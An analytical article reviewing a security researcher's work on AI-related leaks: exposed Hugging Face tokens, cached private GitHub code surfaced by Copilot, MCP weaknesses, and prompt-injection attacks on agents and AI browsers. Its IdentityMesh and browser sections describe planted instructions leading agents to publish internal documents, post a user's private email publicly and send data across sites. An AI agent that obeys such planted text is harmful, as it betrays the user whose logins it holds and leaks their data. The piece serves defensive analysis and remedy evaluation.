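An access token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Developers sometimes publish code with tokens still in it. In November 2023 Lanyado searched GitHub and Hugging Face for tokens that gave access to Hugging Face accounts, and on 4 December he published the results in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (2023). He is the only named author. The post appeared on Lasso's site, which shows that he had joined the company by then.

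He found 1,681 working tokens, whose owners had access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Most of the tokens could not change anything. Of the 1,681, 655 allowed their holder to alter files, and 77 of those worked on an organisation's account. (The 655 were individual users' tokens, not organisations, as TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* has it.)

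Even so, a few tokens gave Lanyado full access to the accounts behind three well-known families of language models: Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia. People had downloaded these models millions of times, and an attacker could have replaced them with tampered versions. To demonstrate the risk, he created a model page called "test" in Meta's account. He could also alter 14 popular datasets and read more than 10,000 private models. He reported no sign that criminals had used any of the tokens.

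Lanyado told the owners of the exposed tokens, and Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware revoked theirs the same day. Hugging Face also fixed a flaw he had found that let a retired type of token still download private models. It blamed users for the exposure, telling TechTarget that they had posted the tokens themselves. Lanyado thought the company should scan for exposed tokens and revoke them, as GitHub already did with its own. Hugging Face then said it was working with GitHub to keep valid tokens out of public code, which was close to what he had asked for.

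This was an ordinary password leak that happened to affect AI companies. His next study of exposed data was about a leak that an AI assistant made worse.

### Private code in Copilot

In August 2024 Lasso's researchers saw a LinkedIn post claiming that OpenAI was training on private GitHub repositories, where developers keep a project's code. They found that ChatGPT was only inventing plausible contents from a repository's name. But that repository had once been public, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, still listed its pages.

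The researchers then looked for their own code. Microsoft's Copilot assistant gave them the real contents of a Lasso repository that had briefly been public by mistake. Bing had saved a copy during that time, and Copilot could apparently still use it.

To measure the problem, the team listed GitHub organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, picked out those no longer public, and searched Bing for saved pages. Lasso Security's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) reports copies from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations. The copies contained more than 300 tokens, keys and other secrets. They also revealed over 100 internal packages that might be vulnerable to dependency confusion, one of the older attacks Lanyado had listed in 2023.

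These totals count what Bing had saved, and the researchers did not report asking Copilot about every repository. All of the repositories had once been public, and some had since been deleted rather than made private. The figure of 16,290 counts GitHub organisations, which are shared accounts that any user can create, so it is not a count of companies. Amazon denied being affected, according to TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025). Lasso removed its references to Amazon's cloud business on legal advice but stood by the research.

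Microsoft's abstract for *Copilot Confessions*, a talk at BlueHat IL 2025, follows the same course as the study, from the claim about ChatGPT to the discovery of the speakers' own code, so Lanyado and Dror almost certainly gave the talk. The abstract describes a planned analysis of "every repo in the world" that had gone from public to private, which is more than the study covered.

Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft rated it "low severity" and called the caching acceptable. It had some grounds for that rating, because nobody had broken into anything. Microsoft soon removed the links to saved pages from Bing, in December according to TechCrunch, though Lasso Security's *Lasso Uncovers Sensitive Private GitHub Repositories from Fortune 500 Companies found Exposed* (2025) dates the change to January 2025. This stopped people from opening the saved pages, but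 Copilot could still access them. On 14 January, after the change, Copilot gave the researchers code from a deleted repository that contained a tool for bypassing the safeguards on Microsoft's own AI services.

In the press release, Lanyado warned that a single prompt could "unintentionally leak sensitive corporate information". The lesson is to replace any key that has ever been public, even for a few minutes. Lasso also told organisations to expect AI companies or search engines to collect such data for training. Its experiment doesn't support this warning, because Copilot had retrieved a saved page and the original claim about training had failed when the team checked it.

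### Four risks in the Model Context Protocol

In these tests Copilot only revealed information. An agent can also change things, and many agents now do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. A developer writes a program called an MCP server, which offers tools such as a Slack search or a way to open a GitHub issue. The agent reads the tools' descriptions to decide which to use.

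In July 2025 Lanyado argued in Security Boulevard's *Critical MCP Vulnerabilities are Slipping Through the Cracks* that security teams were concentrating on prompt injection and missing four weaknesses in this arrangement:

- Malicious server packages: an MCP server that runs on the user's computer is itself a package, so a bad one can run code as soon as someone installs it.
- Spoofed tools: an agent chooses tools largely by name and description, so an attacker can offer a fake "code-review" to an agent that needs the real "code_reviewer".
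- Concentrated privilege: the agent holds the user's access to every connected service. A malicious server can exploit that access by sending back replies that lead the agent to make requests on its behalf.
- Data leaking through shared context: the agent keeps earlier results in its working memory, so a password that one tool returned may reach another tool that should never have seen it.

Lanyado had already studied malicious packages in a different setting, and the spoofed tool is a form of typosquatting in which the model makes the mistake. He overstated the problem of shared context. He wrote that a second tool "now has access to the same context", but MCP does not by itself give each server the whole conversation; a server receives what the agent sends it. Context leaks only if the agent passes on too much or a developer has built a memory that the tools share.

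Lanyado gave no measurements, but two other security companies have published some. GitGuardian counted 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files in 2025, so developers were repeating the mistake he had documented at Hugging Face. Pynt examined 281 MCP servers and found that 72% offered sensitive abilities such as running code, 13% took in text from untrusted sources, and 9% did both (Hulme, 2025, *Emerging Agentic AI Security Vulnerabilities Expose Enterprise Systems to Widespread Identity-based Attacks*).

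Pynt also put the chance of a high-risk combination at 52% for a user with three servers and 92% for a user with ten. Those figures look too high, because if users picked servers at random from Pynt's sample, the chance of having both an untrusted source and a sensitive ability would be about 33% with three servers and 75% with ten. Pynt may have weighted the servers in a way Hulme doesn't describe. The chance rises quickly with each added server in both calculations, which supports Lanyado's point about privilege. But an attack on a risky combination might still fail.

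### IdentityMesh

Later that month, *IdentityMesh* (Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg, 2025) extended the point about concentrated privilege. Someone who uses email, a chat service and GitHub has a separate login for each, so a stranger who can write to them on one service gains no access to the others. An agent working for that person holds all the logins. If it reads a stranger's message in one service and mistakes part of it for an instruction, it may carry out that instruction in another. The second service receives a valid request from its own user. Lasso named the weakness IdentityMesh after this merging of separate logins into one working identity.

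An attack needs a tool that can read sensitive information, a tool that can send or publish it, and some text from the attacker. The researchers described three cases:

- An attacker sent a message through a company's public contact form. A support worker's assistant, asked to prepare replies, gathered internal documents and chat histories and published them on GitHub.
- A company's own agent, built to sort bug reports, copied an attacker's link into a Slack channel, where staff would be inclined to trust it.
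- Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity, read a GitHub page containing planted instructions. Its agent then opened the user's Gmail and posted a private email as a public comment.

Lanyado and his colleagues wrote that they had exploited the weakness, but they did not name the models behind the agents or say how often the attacks worked. Their cases therefore illustrate possible failures without establishing how likely they are. Hulme's article also lists Opera Neon, Microsoft Edge and Chrome's AI Mode as exploitable browsers, but the researchers' own post demonstrates an attack only on Comet. Neither account mentions a reply from Perplexity or any other vendor.

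A few months later, a similar flaw turned up in GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant separate from the Copilot in Lasso's earlier study. Hidden instructions could make it leak private code and secrets through the way it handled images. GitHub responded by turning off image display in the chat, according to OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025). This stopped leaks through images but didn't make the model better at recognising planted instructions. IdentityMesh is harder to fix by disabling a feature, because people often use agents to send messages and publish text.

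### AI browsers and the same-origin policy

Since 1995, ordinary browsers have used a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops code on one origin, roughly a website, from reading another's data. For example, a malicious page open in one tab can't read the balance of a bank account open in the next.

In December 2025 Lanyado argued in *Convenience or Catastrophe*, published in Security Boulevard, that AI browsers undo this protection. The policy controls what code can do, but "AI agents move meaning, not code", he wrote. An agent reads a page much as a person would, remembers what it read, and types it somewhere else. Because it uses the person's real logins, the browser's older defences have nothing unusual to detect. He acknowledged that OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet limited what their agents could do across sites, but he called those limits "porous" and offered no test of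 them.

Other researchers soon published tests. In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reported attacks on several AI browsers in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. Its researchers got agents to repeat false information, silently log users into an attacker's account, and take data from one site and send it elsewhere. In one test, a direct message on Instagram was enough to extract the names of a user's contacts when the user asked for a summary. The firm wrote that the models' training to refuse harmful requests "was not a real obstacle in practice". It didn't name the browsers because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure.

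The thefts that carried data between sites needed the same three ingredients as IdentityMesh. Other attacks needed fewer, and planted text alone could make an agent repeat false information. Trail of Bits treated none of these attacks as a new class of problem. It compared the cross-site thefts to cross-site request forgery, a well-known attack in which a malicious page uses the victim's existing login on another site. The comparison makes Lanyado's warning less novel but easier to believe, because browser makers and web developers spent years building defences against that attack.

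In April 2026 researchers at the University of Washington presented a study of seven AI browsers. Four of them, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Perplexity Comet, had weaknesses that could let attackers bypass the same-origin policy. The team carried out a full attack only on Atlas, where a malicious page stole information from the harmless page it was embedded in. They found the conditions for similar attacks in the other three. Some agents also mixed information from different sites when compressing their memories, so an instruction that an agent had rejected on a suspicious page might later reappear with no record of its source.

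These results support Lanyado's main claim but not its full breadth. He wrote as if every AI browser erased the boundary, but the Washington team found large differences, and browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Microsoft's browser, which Hulme had listed as exploitable, was apparently among the seven but not the four. AI browsers also still apply the policy to ordinary code on web pages, though their agents can bypass it to an extent that depends on what the browser's maker lets them do.

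Among the browser makers, OpenAI and Perplexity declined the Washington team's report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the team, which Microsoft partly funded. The browsers may have improved since April, but the safeguards Lanyado had called porous were still porous then.

### Do his remedies stand without Lasso?

Lanyado approaches AI risk as a penetration tester would. He writes about outsiders exploiting a helpful system, not about AI systems pursuing their own goals. He assumes that attackers will sometimes fool a model, so he looks for protection in the permissions and connections around it, which he called "the glue" in the July article.

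Some of Lanyado's advice resembles what his employer, Lasso, sells. In *IdentityMesh*, he and his colleagues recommended an "MCP gateway", a program that sits between an agent and its tools, hides sensitive data and monitors for unusual activity. Lasso already sold similar monitoring. In December 2025 Lanyado wrote that the new challenge was to validate the intent behind every action. Lasso announced a product for this on 17 February 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Lasso Unveils 'Intent Security' to Police Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Help Net Security describes it as a "behavioral intent framework" for securing agents while they run.

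He proposed four controls for AI browsers: keep information from one site out of work on another, ask a person before sensitive or irreversible actions, separate the agent's memory and logins for each task, and monitor the agent for irregular behaviour. Only monitoring is close to Lasso's business, and browser makers would have to build most of the rest. Trail of Bits arrived at similar ideas from its own tests.

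Trail of Bits proposed an exact rule for keeping sites apart. An agent that has read nothing from outside may contact any site. Once it has read material from one site, it may contact only that site, and after reading from two or more it may contact none. This would stop most of the thefts described above, but it would also prevent an agent from comparing hotels on two sites and then booking a room, which is the sort of task people want these browsers for. The firm considers the approach flexible if designers implement it well, but the strict version would greatly limit what users could do.

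Separating logins has a similar drawback. Trail of Bits suggested running the agent's tools in an isolated browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. This protects the accounts, but the user has to log in again whenever the agent needs one.

Human approval is easy to add, but people stop checking carefully when they are asked too often or given too much to read. Trail of Bits warned that people asked to review long documents will probably accept them unread, and called the result "security theater". Lanyado's browser article avoids some of this by reserving approval for actions such as payments, publishing and file transfers. *IdentityMesh* calls for approval far more often, whenever information passes from one system to another. The support worker in its first example handles hundreds of tickets a day and would soon be approving requests without reading them.

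Monitoring has the weakest independent support of the four. A monitor usually needs its own model to judge an agent's intent, and an attacker can try to fool that model too. A rule about which sites an agent may contact doesn't depend on judging intent. Monitoring can still be useful as a second line of defence. *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, covers guardrails, system design and tools as well as the models themselves. The idea that agents need protection outside the model therefore doesn't come only from Lasso, which sells such protection. None of these studies tested how well Lasso's own monitor works.

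The simplest remedy Lanyado offers is to give an agent only the access its task requires, and it also has the best evidence behind it. In the Washington study, the least risky browser, Firefox's AI Mode, could also do the least. The researchers knew of no clear way to fix the others without removing some of their abilities.
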